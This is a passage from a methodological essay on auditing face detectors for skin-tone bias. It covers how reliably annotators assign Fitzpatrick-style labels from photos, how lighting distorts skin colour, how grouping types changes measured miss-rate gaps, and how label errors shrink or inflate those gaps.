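Centaur Labs also let workers answer "not applicable" or report that an image was unsuitable. Without such an option, annotators have to guess when a face is in deep shadow, and the guess looks like any other label in the data. But if an auditor drops the uncertain faces, the test set loses many of the images that a detector is most likely to miss. It is better to keep them and report their miss rate separately.

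Few projects document these choices. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure, analysed the uncertainty of the labels and gave the distribution of skin tones. Of the other 41 papers, 34 did not analyse uncertainty, 10 did not describe the procedure, 8 did not name the scale and 7 did not make clear who the annotators were.

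### How often annotators agree

Researchers used photo-assigned labels for several years before anyone tested how consistently people assigned them to faces. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, had three people independently rate two samples of MORPH photographs of African-American men, nearly 2,000 images in total. All three raters agreed on the label for 36% of the images in one sample and 31% in the other.

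The team then tried to make the ratings more consistent. Showing an example face for each of the six labels next to the photograph did not help, but correcting the colours using the grey background shared by all the mugshots helped slightly. After both changes, any two raters were within one step of each other on at least 89% of images. The example faces came from IJB-C, whose own labels were assigned from photographs, and the team's paper shows several IJB-C faces that the team considered mislabelled. Because the types have no official colours, any reference chart depends on somebody's earlier judgement.

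In a later version of the study, *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues had six raters label 1,871 of the photographs, again with colour correction and example faces. All six agreed on only 2.5% of images. The lightest and darkest ratings were within one step of each other on 51.6% of images and within two steps on 86%.

Some of the fall from about a third to 2.5% comes from having more raters. If each rater independently gives an image its most common label 70% of the time, three raters will all choose that label for 34% of images, and six will for 12%. But 12% is well above 2.5%, so the six raters were probably also less consistent.

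The narrow range of skin tones in the MORPH photographs inflates the agreement figures. All the photographs show Black men, so the six raters' consensus labels varied little, averaging 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.65. A program that labeled every photograph V would have been within one step of the consensus on nearly all of them. Agreement within one step is therefore not very informative when most of the faces have similar skin tones.

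Dermatologists are not much more consistent. Groh and colleagues asked three of them to label 320 textbook images of skin conditions. Each pair chose the same label for 50 to 55% of the images and were within one step of each other for 92 to 94%. These images are harder to label than portraits in some ways, because disease can change skin colour and many images show only a patch of the body.

### Choosing an agreement statistic

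The same labels can look reliable or unreliable depending on the statistic. Groh and colleagues print the full cross-tabulation for two of their dermatologists, which makes it possible to calculate several statistics from one set of labels. For the 311 images to which both gave a label from I to VI:

| Label | Used by first dermatologist | Used by second | Used by both for the same image | Agreement |
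|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 15 | 5 | 40% |
| II | 100 | 81 | 50 | 55% |
| III | 97 | 93 | 50 | 53% |
| IV | 47 | 44 | 20 | 44% |
| V | 44 | 48 | 25 | 54% |
| VI | 13 | 30 | 12 | 56% |

The last column is twice the number of images to which both dermatologists gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two used it. Overall, they gave the same label to 52% of the images and were within one step of each other on 95%. The correlation between their labels was 0.84.

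Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each dermatologist used each label, they would have agreed on about 23% of images by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.52 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23), or about 0.38, which most researchers would call fair at best. A weighted version of kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. It gives 0.82 for the same labels, which sounds excellent. The contrast also appears with ten tones instead of six. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.939 between annotators who chose exactly the same tone for only 38.8% of images.

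A correlation of 0.84 or a weighted kappa of 0.82 means that the dermatologists ranked the images similarly, but they can still have put the same people in different groups. The second dermatologist chose the darker label for 103 images and the lighter one for 46, so much of the disagreement comes from where each of them set the boundaries between labels. The difference is greatest at the dark end, where the second dermatologist gave label VI to 30 images and the first called 17 of those V. An auditor reporting a miss rate for label VI would have had more than twice as many images with the second dermatologist's labels as with the first's.

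Larger panels can also set different boundaries between skin types. In Fitzpatrick17k, Scale AI's consensus put 2,947 images in label I, while Centaur Labs' put 5,561 there, although the two were within one step of each other on 85% of images. The number of people of each type reported in a dataset's documentation may therefore depend heavily on which company did the labelling.

Using more annotators reduces random error. When Groh and colleagues averaged the ratings of three Scale AI workers per image, the result correlated with a dermatologist's labels at 0.74. The correlation rose to 0.84 with 12 workers and levelled off at about 0.88 with larger crowds. Three labels per face are therefore probably too few, and far more than 12 add little. But averaging cannot remove an error that most annotators share, and some images remain difficult for everyone. On 70 images where the two companies'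 labels differed by more than one step, the dermatologists' labels correlated with each other at only 0.59 to 0.66.

### Labels assigned by a program

A program is an attractive alternative to human raters because it always gives the same answer for the same image. The usual method calculates the individual typology angle (ITA) from the pixels and converts it into six classes. In the second MORPH study, the program found and cropped the face, removed everything except skin, averaged the remaining pixels and calculated the angle. The standard ITA classes did not match the human labels, so the team chose new boundaries based on the human ratings of the same photographs.

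Even with these fitted boundaries, the program matched the six raters' consensus on only about 25% of images and came within one step on 73.7%. Its labels averaged 4.2, one step lighter than the raters' 5.2. The first study had found 55 to 56% exact agreement and at least 96% within one step. The team changed both the raters and the colour-correction method between the two studies, and neither paper establishes which change mattered. Groh and colleagues also tuned their ITA boundaries to match the dermatologists, and still got exact agreement of only 27 to 40%.

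The second study also includes a few people who appear in several photographs. The table gives the labels, numbered from 1 to 6, for the five men with four photographs each.

| Man | Consensus of six raters | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 4, 2, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 5, 6, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5, 4, 5, 5 |
| 5 | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 4, 5 |

The raters' consensus label never varied by more than one step for any man, while the program's label varied for all five men, and by two steps for two of them. Five men are too few to estimate error rates, and Krishnapriya and colleagues call the examples anecdotal. But the photographs were taken in a controlled setting with a grey background, so a program would probably do worse on ordinary snapshots.

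Automatic labelling can also distort a face-detection audit by leaving out faces that are hard to detect. The program had to find each face before labelling it, and its detector, the widely used Dlib, failed on 11 photographs, which the team dropped from the study. In an audit, those could be the faces that matter most. Auditors who want to label faces automatically should crop them using the boxes drawn by annotators, so that a detector's failure doesn't exclude any.

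### What the camera does to skin colour

A program's label can change between photographs of the same person because the camera records reflected light, which depends on both the skin and the light falling on it. A face turned away from a lamp receives less light. A longer exposure or wider aperture lets more light into the camera, and the camera's software then adjusts brightness and colour. Dark skin in bright light can produce the same pixel values as lighter skin in shade.

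The effect is large even for ordinary differences in exposure. For most colours, L\* is 116 times the cube root of the reflected share of light, minus 16. Skin that reflects 18% of the light has an L\* of about 50. Doubling the exposure makes it look as if it reflects 36%, and L\* rises to about 67. If b\* was 20 in the first photograph, the ITA rises from −1° to 33°. This moves the skin from the "brown" class past "tan" to "intermediate".

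Howard and colleagues had photographs of their 345 volunteers, taken with a range of cameras on the test day and during the preceding years, and calculated the average L\* of the facial skin in each one. The gap between a volunteer's lightest and darkest photographs averaged 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers. The mean L\* of the two racial groups differed by only 13 units.

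Comparing those figures directly somewhat overstates the problem, because the range grows with the number of photographs, and there were about 18 per person. If the values followed a bell curve, a range of 38 units across 18 photographs would correspond to a standard deviation of about 10, which is still nearly as large as the difference between the groups. These photographs all came from one laboratory with standard office lighting, so pictures from the web, which include sunlight, flash and night scenes, are likely to vary more.

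The team then checked which controls brought the photographs closer to the colorimeter readings, and found that differences between cameras were a major source of the variation. The correlation was 0.45 with different cameras and dates. It rose to 0.78 when they used only photographs from the day of the colorimeter reading and adjusted for the average lightness of each camera's images. It reached 0.92 when they used a single webcam and subtracted the lightness of a neutral grey background from that of the face.

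The grey background can be used to correct skin colour because its true colour is known. If it looks too bright in a photograph, the face is probably too bright by a similar amount. The correction fails when the light on the face differs from the light on the background, or when the software mistakes part of the person for background. In two photographs of the first man in the table above, the background sample may include hair or shirt pixels. Most photographs in face-detection test sets contain nothing of known colour to use as a reference.

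### Perceived race and the annotator

Howard and colleagues calculated lightness from pixels, so their figures don't directly measure the errors of human annotators. People can partly allow for lighting. Krishnapriya and colleagues show faces that six raters labelled VI but the program labelled II because of bright highlights on the forehead, cheeks and nose. They suggest that the raters looked at the jaw and neck, where there was less glare. The dermatologist Jenna Lester and colleagues, who labelled photographs in medical papers on Covid-19, thought that lighting might shift a label by a step or two but was unlikely to make type V or VI skin look like type I, II or III. The MORPH results support this for the human consensus but not for the program.

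Krishnapriya and colleagues acknowledge that raters who realised the men were African-American may also have taken this into account when choosing a label. Howard and colleagues cite experiments by Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji in which the perceived race of a face affected how light people judged it to be. If raters use race in this way, their labels will be stable from one photograph to the next, but partly because they reflect race and not skin tone. A gap in miss rates between labels II and V would then be partly due to differences in perceived race.

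Barrett and colleagues tested how the procedure affects labels in an experiment with 165 annotators in the United States. Each annotator rated six images, either portraits from IJB-C or pictures of skin conditions from Fitzpatrick17k, most of which did not show a whole face. The reference colours came from either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale and ran from light to dark or from dark to light. Annotators marked a lower and an upper bound on a continuous scale instead of picking one label, so the researchers could use the width of the range to measure each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people.

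Only the type of image significantly affected agreement between annotators, who agreed more about portraits than about pictures of skin conditions. Seeing a face may help people judge the lighting, but it also gives them information about race, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Cropping images to a patch of cheek would hide the person's race but also remove the shadows and surroundings that help annotators allow for the light. Auditors could label some faces both cropped and uncropped to see how much the labels change.

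Annotators generally gave narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty, when the scale's colours ran from dark to light, except when they used the Fitzpatrick colours to rate pictures of skin conditions. Narrower ranges are not necessarily more accurate, and the experiment had no instrument readings to check them against. Auditors should at least use the same order for all annotators and report it.

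The annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their labels, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because 78% of the annotators were White and few had dark skin. Where annotators live does seem to affect their labels. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) found a significant effect of region using the Monk scale, with five annotators per image in each of several regions.

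### Whether to call the labels Fitzpatrick types

Howard and colleagues object to the name because nobody interviewed the people shown, an objection that dates back to an October 2020 presentation. In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, the sociologist Ellis Monk reproduces the presentation's slides, which include the warning that six-point skin-tone schemes "have been conflated with FST" (Fitzpatrick skin type).

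Other researchers have moved towards this position. Krishnapriya and colleagues called their ratings Fitzpatrick skin types in 2021, but in the later version they call the scale "Apparent Skin Tone" and write that ratings from images are not, strictly speaking, on the Fitzpatrick scale. Groh and colleagues distinguish "clinical" from "estimated" Fitzpatrick skin type. Hazirbas and colleagues call their labels apparent skin tone but keep the Fitzpatrick scale because it is widely used, even though they cite research calling it unreliable and a poor descriptor of skin tone. Meta's *Casual Conversations Dataset Version 2.0* (2023) reports that annotators labelled apparent skin tone in the second version of the dataset on both the Fitzpatrick and the Monk scale.

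Changing the name would not settle whether the labels are useful. There is a reasonable case that they are, since a detector receives only pixels. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about race, arguing that computer vision works only with what is visible on the surface, so skin-tone labels can be closer to the model's actual input. On this view, a label based on the image would be a better audit variable than a true Fitzpatrick type, even if the true type were easy to obtain.

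This is a good argument for recording apparent skin colour, but a weaker one for the labels that audits use. If the colour in the image is what matters, the average L\* of the facial pixels measures it more directly than a person choosing among six categories. Annotators partly correct for lighting, so their labels reflect a mix of apparent colour and skin tone that varies with the annotator and the image. Giving each person one label for all their images, as Casual Conversations does, moves the label further from apparent colour.

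The objection to the name is therefore right, and accepting it has very few drawbacks. "Fitzpatrick type" suggests a medical interview that never took place and gives the labels the authority of a clinical scale. "Photo-assigned label on a six-point scale" describes what the annotators did.

### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor should have at least two people label every face independently and publish the full cross-tabulation, so that readers can calculate their own statistics. Agreement for each label matters more than overall agreement, because the darkest and lightest labels usually have the fewest faces. Each label's agreement rate also needs a margin of error. In the dermatologists' data, the second dermatologist labeled 30 images VI, and the first gave 12 of them the same label. That is 40%, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%.

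An auditor who has a second complete set of labels can repeat the whole analysis with it. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), a study of dermatology images, used Scale AI's labels for Fitzpatrick17k in its main analysis. Because an independent audit had found the dataset's labels inconsistent, the study then checked its results with Centaur Labs' labels. A gap that appears with only one company's labels is not a finding about skin tone. Finding the gap with both sets makes it more credible, although the sets may share the same errors.

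An auditor can test whether labels depend on the photograph as well as the person by mixing several photographs of the same people into the labelling queue, without telling the annotators, and counting how often the label changes and by how many steps. It helps if the lighting varies. Casual Conversations includes bright and dark videos of many of the same actors, so annotators could label the two separately. If people tend to get darker labels in the dark videos, poor lighting is affecting the labels, and it may also be causing the detector to miss faces.

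To check whether the labels are correct, the auditor needs instrument readings of skin colour from some of the people in the test set. Annotators may consistently make the same mistake, which neither agreement nor repeat images would reveal. The readings should cover enough people with each label, including people from different racial groups, and the annotators should not see them. The auditor can then compare the average and spread of L\* for each label. If Black and White people with the same label differ clearly in measured skin colour, the annotators have probably been using race to assign labels.

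Measuring people's skin colour is practical when the auditor has recruited them, as Facebook did with its actors. If a colorimeter is unavailable, photographs taken with one camera against a grey background are a good substitute, since measurements from such photographs had a correlation of 0.92 with colorimeter readings in Maryland. When the photographs come from the web, the auditor usually can't reach the people in them, but can still have the same annotators label photographs of other people whose skin colour has been measured, ideally taken with a similar mix of cameras and lighting. This tests the annotators' judgement, but not how far the cameras distorted skin colour in the audit's own images.

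## Grouping the six types before comparing detection rates

Once every face has a label from I to VI, most auditors merge some of the six types before comparing detection rates. How they merge them can by itself make the measured gap for the same detector two or three times as large. Label errors are a separate problem, so we assume here that every label is correct. We use "type" for both Fitzpatrick types from interviews and labels assigned from photos, because grouping affects both in the same way.

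### Why auditors merge types

Some types have very few faces. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a paper on auditing face datasets, puts type I at roughly 2 to 5% of the world's population, so a representative set of 1,000 faces would contain only 20 to 50 of them. In practice, the darker types are more often the scarce ones. *Skin Tone in the Wild* reports that darker tones are under-represented in several widely used face datasets. Buolamwini and Gebru counted 302 people of types IV to VI among the 2,194 they could use from Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, and 102 among the 500 in IJB-A. At least one of those three types therefore has 34 people or fewer in IJB-A.

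Merging also simplifies the statistics. Six types form 15 pairs, and an auditor who tests every pair at the usual 5% level has a good chance of finding a difference where none exists. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold falls to 0.0033 for six types and 0.017 for three groups, but stays at 0.05 for two groups, which need only one test. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, used this correction with FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images that Sony AI collected with the subjects' consent. They kept all six skin-tone categories, but combining these with age, pronouns and ancestry produced 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. When comparing the best and worst groups, they left out any group with fewer than ten people.

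Buolamwini and Gebru had another reason for merging, which was to make their results less sensitive to labels that were one step off.

### Common groupings

There is no standard way to group the six types. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, cites Barrett and colleagues' review as evidence that computer-vision researchers divide skin tones in many ways. The best-known split separates types I–III from types IV–VI. Buolamwini and Gebru used it, as did the audit *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022).

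Other auditors use three pairs: light (I–II), medium (III–IV) and dark (V–VI). Hazirbas and colleagues call this a common way to reduce the scale's bias, since by their count three types cover white skin, two cover brown and only one covers black. Each pair contains about a third of the actors in their Casual Conversations dataset. But pairing cannot correct the bias they describe, because merging V with VI removes one of the few distinctions the scale makes among darker-skinned people. They released the unmerged labels, so other researchers can choose their own groups.

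Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, used the three pairs to study software that classifies facial expressions. Of the 761 images they sampled from two datasets, only 4%, or about 30, fell into the darkest pair. Even after merging the types, they had too few dark-skinned people to test whether the datasets' emotion labels were biased against them.

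An auditor who has too few faces only for type I can merge types I and II and keep five groups. *Exploring Skin Tone Diversity in a Plastic Surgery Resident Education Curriculum* groups the types unevenly, as I–III, IV–V and VI, which at least keeps the darkest type separate.

### One detector, several gaps

A hypothetical detector misses 1% of type I faces, 1% of type II, 2% of type III, 3% of type IV, 5% of type V and 9% of type VI on a test set with equal numbers of each type. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest group miss rates, and the standard deviation of all the group rates (dividing by the number of groups).

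| Grouping | Miss rates (%) | Gap (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Five groups, I and II merged | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Three pairs | 1, 2.5, 7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| I–III, IV–V, VI | 1.3, 4, 9 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| I–III, IV–VI | 1.3, 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| I–IV, V–VI | 1.8, 7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Every row uses the same detector and faces. The miss rates for types I and VI differ by 8 points, but the usual split at III/IV gives a gap of only 4.3 points because it averages the 9% miss rate for type VI with the much lower rates for IV and V. Moving the split to IV/V raises the gap to 5.3 points.

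The mix of types within a group matters as much as the boundary. Suppose the darker group is 70% type IV, 20% type V and 10% type VI, while the lighter group stays the same. The darker group's miss rate is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.0%, and the gap is 2.7 points. If the type IV and type VI shares are swapped, the miss rate is 7.6% and the gap is 6.3 points. Two auditors could test the same detector with the same split and correct labels, and one would report a gap more than twice the other's.

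Audits with different groupings or different mixes of skin types therefore cannot be compared directly. If both auditors publish the number of faces and misses for each type, a reader can recalculate the gaps with the same boundary and weights. Giving IV, V and VI equal weight brings both gaps in the example back to 4.3 points. Equal weighting makes the estimate less precise when one type is scarce. With 140 faces of type IV, 40 of V and 20 of VI, it raises the standard error of the darker group's miss rate from 1.4 to 2.5 points, because a third of the estimate comes from only 20 faces.

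*Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (2022), a study of image-matching models, calculates gaps between "the mean value over the 3 lightest" types and the same mean for the three darkest. This mean could be an average of the three type-level results or an average over all the images in the group. The two can differ when some types have more images than others, so an auditor should specify which one they used.

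Real results can also be hard to fit into two groups. Hazirbas and colleagues reported the precision of five deepfake detectors for each skin type. All five did worst on types V and VI but better on IV than on II or III. A split between III and IV would put one of the better-scoring types in the darker group and make the disparity look smaller. Deepfake detection is a different task from face detection, but a face detector could show the same pattern.

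### Why the standard deviation depends on the grouping

The standard deviation of the group rates depends on how the types are grouped, even though it doesn't require choosing two groups to compare. In the invented example, it falls from 2.8 points with six types to 2.5 with three pairs and 2.2 with two groups, because merging types averages away the differences within each group.

The standard deviation also depends on the formula used. Many statistics programs divide by the number of groups minus one, which gives 3.1 points for the six types, the three pairs and the III/IV split, so the apparent decline disappears. These three values match by coincidence, since the split at IV/V gives 3.7. An auditor who reports a standard deviation should give the formula as well as the groups.

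Small samples push the figure in the opposite direction, because chance alone makes groups differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of group differences, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, come out too large on average. For the variance (the square of the standard deviation, dividing by the number of groups minus one), they derived the size of the error:

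expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 3.5% for every skin type. With 100 faces per type, chance alone gives the six measured miss rates a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. With the same 600 faces in two groups of 300, the figure is about 1.1 points. An auditor who moved from two groups to six could mistake the added noise for a disparity revealed by the finer grouping.

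The correction is to estimate the average squared standard error and subtract it from the measured variance, setting any negative result to zero. The margin of error is often estimated with the bootstrap, which redraws faces at random from the sample many times and recalculates the result each time. Redrawing adds a second layer of noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a larger amount from each redrawn variance. In their simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, 95% intervals never included the true variance of zero, with or without the first correction. With both corrections, more than 99% did. They also tested a model that predicts income from census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences in its true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

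### Differences inside a group or type

Merging skin types can hide a much higher error rate for one of them. In *Gender Shades*, the three gender classifiers had error rates of at most 34.7% for women of types IV to VI. For women of type VI alone, the darkest type, MIT News reports that two of the systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, only slightly better than guessing, which would be wrong about half the time.

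Keeping all six types would have shown this, but a single type can hide differences in the same way. Suppose the invented detector misses 6% of faces in the lighter half of type VI and 12% in the darker half, for an average of 9%. If 80% of the type VI faces in a test set came from the lighter half, the miss rate would be 7.2%. If 80% came from the darker half, it would be 10.8%. Either figure would be reported as the miss rate for type VI. The risk is greatest for types V and VI. Most of the Black women whom Sommers and colleagues surveyed chose type VI, so an audit using those answers would treat them as one group.

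The medical descriptions contain no colour measurements, so they do not help an auditor set boundaries within or between types. In *Fairness is in the details*, types IV and V both tan quickly and rarely burn, but type IV skin is "olive" and type V skin is "dark". In *Histomorphometric analysis of the skin of women during the reproductive period*, by Inforzato, Carbonel and colleagues, both types are "light brown" and differ only in how they react to the sun. The table from Cohen and colleagues describes type IV as white. The most common split in computer vision is therefore at the edge of type IV, which is described as white, olive or light brown depending on the source.

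Researchers who calculate types from pixels have to choose the colour boundaries themselves. *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* uses individual typology angle (ITA), with type III from 30° to 40°, type IV from 20° to 30° and type VI below 10°. Its type VI combines the standard brown and dark ITA classes, so the miss rate for that type would depend heavily on how many faces came from each class.

### When a coarse split is reasonable

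Finer groups are useful only if they contain enough faces. *Envisage* (2026), a study of software that previews the results of nose surgery, reports results on the ten-tone Monk scale for 65 faces. Of these, 58 fell into two neighbouring tones, five tones had no faces at all, and the darkest tone with separate results had four. Those four had a lower similarity score than the others, but four faces are too few to draw conclusions, as the paper notes.

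The same problem can arise with a few hundred faces. In the invented example, a darker group of 200 with the 70/20/10 mix contains 20 type VI faces. If the true miss rate for type VI is 9%, the detector has a 15% chance of finding all 20, and the audit would then show no misses for the type it misses most often. An auditor needs about 350 type VI faces to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, whereas 200 faces are enough to measure the merged group's overall miss rate to within about 2.7 points.

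A coarse split can also be more likely to detect some disparity. With 100 faces of each type, the 4.3-point gap between I–III and IV–VI is about 2.9 standard errors from zero. The 8-point gap between types I and VI is only 2.6 standard errors from zero, because that comparison uses only a third of the faces. A two-group comparison is therefore a reasonable main result for a small audit, provided that the auditor reports the mix of skin types within each group and doesn't present the IV–VI average as the miss rate for the darkest-skinned people. The counts for all six types should still appear in an appendix so that later researchers can combine them with other data.

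The auditor should choose where to divide the types before seeing the results, because someone who tried every split could report whichever gap suited their case. Six ordered types can be split into two groups at five places, and in the invented example the gap in detection rates ranges from 3.0 percentage points (I against the rest) to 6.6 (VI against the rest).

### Using continuous skin tone

An auditor with a continuous measure of skin tone, such as L\* or ITA, can avoid groups by modelling the miss rate as a smooth function of tone. The usual starting point is logistic regression:

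log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × tone

Here p is the probability that the detector misses a face, and the data determine a and b. Every face contributes to the estimate, and the auditor can report the predicted miss rate at fixed values, such as an L\* of 65 and an L\* of 35, with a margin of error for each. Readers can then compare two audits at the same tones even if one tested many more dark-skinned people. Both audits must still measure tone in the same way and use similarly difficult photographs.

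The model should allow for a curve, because a straight line may not fit the data. In the invented example, the odds of a miss are the same for types I and II and then rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at each step, so a straight line would fit the light end poorly. Results also do not always follow the order of the tones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) found that software for matching two photographs of one person generally did worse on darker skin in the IJB-B benchmark, but did better on the darkest of six classes than on the four next-darkest. Where there are few faces, usually at the ends of the scale, the fitted curve depends mostly on the type of curve chosen, and the margin of error may not fully reflect that.

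Many readers and regulators still want results by group. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, propose a method called FairGroups that chooses boundaries on a continuous scale according to where outcomes change. It divides the scale into many small intervals, tries every way of joining neighbours into a set number of groups, and scores each grouping:

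score = sum over groups of (share of people in the group) × (group rate − overall rate)²

The method selects the grouping with the highest score. With two groups in the invented example, the split at IV/V scores 6.13, the split at V/VI scores 6.05, and the conventional split at III/IV scores 4.69. The gap is larger at V/VI than at IV/V, but IV/V scores higher because the score also takes account of group size.

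Shilova and colleagues tested FairGroups on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a set of celebrity pictures. They looked at whether a classifier labelled each woman "Attractive", an admittedly biased label chosen for illustration. With six groups, FairGroups scored 0.092 and Fitzpatrick-style ITA classes scored 0.078. FairGroups was almost guaranteed to score higher on CelebA, because it searches for the grouping that maximises the score on that data. The results on a second set of photographs, FFHQ, are better evidence. There, the boundaries chosen on CelebA scored 0.090 and the ITA classes scored 0.079.

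They also grouped faces by both lightness and hue. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) had proposed using both to measure apparent skin colour, because people with equally light skin can differ in how red or yellow it is. With four groups on CelebA, fixed boundaries scored 0.054 and FairGroups scored 0.084. One group that seemed to have an average outcome under the fixed boundaries was close to 20 percentage points below average once the boundaries moved.

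That study did not test face detectors, but its method would work with missed faces as the outcome. It suits a developer who wants to find where a detector fails. It is less suitable for comparing detectors, because each could have different groups. The user also still has to choose the number of groups. Because the method selects boundaries that make differences look large, an auditor should choose the boundaries using half the people and measure the gap on the other half.

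Regression also lets an auditor include other possible causes of failure. Xiang and colleagues did this for software that detects whole bodies, after tests on FHIBE and another dataset had produced opposite results about which skin tones it handled better. For one detector, a major factor was how much of the body was visible. Among images with most of the body in view, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones.

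## How wrong labels change the measured gap

Annotators often disagree about a face by one or more Fitzpatrick types, so an audit that uses their labels will put some people in the wrong group. The effect on the measured gap depends on whether annotators make more mistakes on the faces that the detector misses. Epidemiologists have worked out most of the theory of these errors, because their records of who smoked or who handled a chemical are often wrong too.

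Label error is non-differential if, among people with the same true group, annotators mislabel faces the detector missed as often as faces it found. Otherwise, it is differential. A person's true group is the one an accurate measurement of skin tone would give. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* uses the same distinction for medical studies. It gives the usual rule that non-differential error makes an effect look smaller, with some exceptions, and a face-detection audit can easily be one of them.

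### Errors unrelated to misses

Suppose the detector misses a share D of darker-skinned people and a share L of lighter-skinned people. Let a be the share of "darker" labels that are right and b the share of "lighter" labels that are right. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

measured miss rate for "darker" = a × D + (1 − a) × L

measured miss rate for "lighter" = b × L + (1 − b) × D

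Subtracting the second line from the first gives the attenuation formula:

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

If a detector misses 6% of darker-skinned people and 2% of lighter-skinned people, and 80% of the labels in each group are correct, the measured miss rates are 5.2% and 2.8%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. The detector misses darker-skinned people three times as often as lighter-skinned people, but the measured ratio is about 1.9.

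*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the same relation for software trained to treat two groups equally. The paper uses it to set a stricter fairness limit during training, so that a model that meets this limit on the wrong labels also meets the original limit on the true groups. When a and b sum to 1, the labels carry no information, and the measured gap is zero whatever the detector does. When they sum to less than 1, the measured gap has the opposite sign to the true gap.

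The shares a and b depend on how many people of each group are in the test set, as well as on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose annotators correctly label 90% of darker-skinned people and 90% of lighter-skinned people. With 1,000 people in each group, a and b are both 0.9, and a true gap of 4 points is measured as 3.2. With 100 darker-skinned people and 900 lighter-skinned people, the annotators label 180 people "darker," and half of those labels are wrong. The same 4-point gap is then measured as about 2 points. When an audit includes few darker-skinned people, the group labeled "darker" is therefore small and also contains a larger share of mislabeled lighter-skinned people.

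*Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) shows the same dependence in simulated medical studies where exposure was recorded correctly for 80% of exposed people and 80% of unexposed people. A true risk ratio of 2 appeared as 1.50 when half the people were exposed and as 1.27 when a tenth were.

The formula describes the average over many repetitions of an audit, and chance can make the measured gap in a single audit larger than the true one. Researchers often defend uncorrected results as conservative, but a single audit doesn't justify that assumption. In one of Jurek and colleagues' scenarios, the true risks were 1% and 1.5%, which are realistic miss rates for a good face detector. Each simulated study had 5,000 people per group, again with 80% of each group recorded correctly. The measured ratio averaged 1.28, but it was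 above the true ratio of 1.5 in 19% of the 10,000 simulated studies and below 1, the wrong direction, in 9%.

The rule also requires the error to be exactly non-differential. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which error that is only approximately non-differential fails to shrink an association. Low miss rates make an audit sensitive to small differences in labeling error. Suppose a detector misses 2.5% of 10,000 darker-skinned people and 2% of 10,000 lighter-skinned people. If annotators mislabel 10% of both groups, the measured gap is 0.4 points, below the true gap of 0.5. If they instead mislabel 15% of the lighter-skinned people the detector missed, and still 10% of everyone else, only ten more people are mislabeled, but the measured gap is 0.6 points, above the true gap.

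### Several types at once

With more than two groups, each measured miss rate is a weighted average of all the true ones. If q_ij is the share of people with label i who truly belong to type j, then:

measured rate for label i = q_i1 × (true rate of type 1) + q_i2 × (true rate of type 2) + …

If the shares are arranged in a matrix Q with one row per label, the measured rates equal Q multiplied by the true rates. *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable* (Wang and Gustafson, 2014) uses this form for six ordered categories, the same number as on the Fitzpatrick scale. With two groups, the equation reduces to the attenuation formula.

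The table applies it to the invented detector from the comparison of groupings, again with equal numbers of each type. For types II to V, annotators label 70% of faces correctly, 15% as the type below and 15% as the type above. Types I and VI have only one neighbouring type, so annotators label 85% of those faces correctly.

| Type | True miss rate (%) | Measured miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.00 | 1.00 |
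| II | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| III | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| IV | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| V | 5.00 | 5.30 |
| VI | 9.00 | 8.40 |

The gap between types I and VI shrinks from 8 points to 7.4, as expected from the usual rule. The gap between types I and V grows from 4 points to 4.3, although the error is non-differential. People wrongly labelled type VI all belong to lighter types, which have lower miss rates here, so type VI's measured miss rate can only fall. People wrongly labelled type V come from both type IV and type VI, and those from type VI raise its measured rate more than those from type IV lower it.

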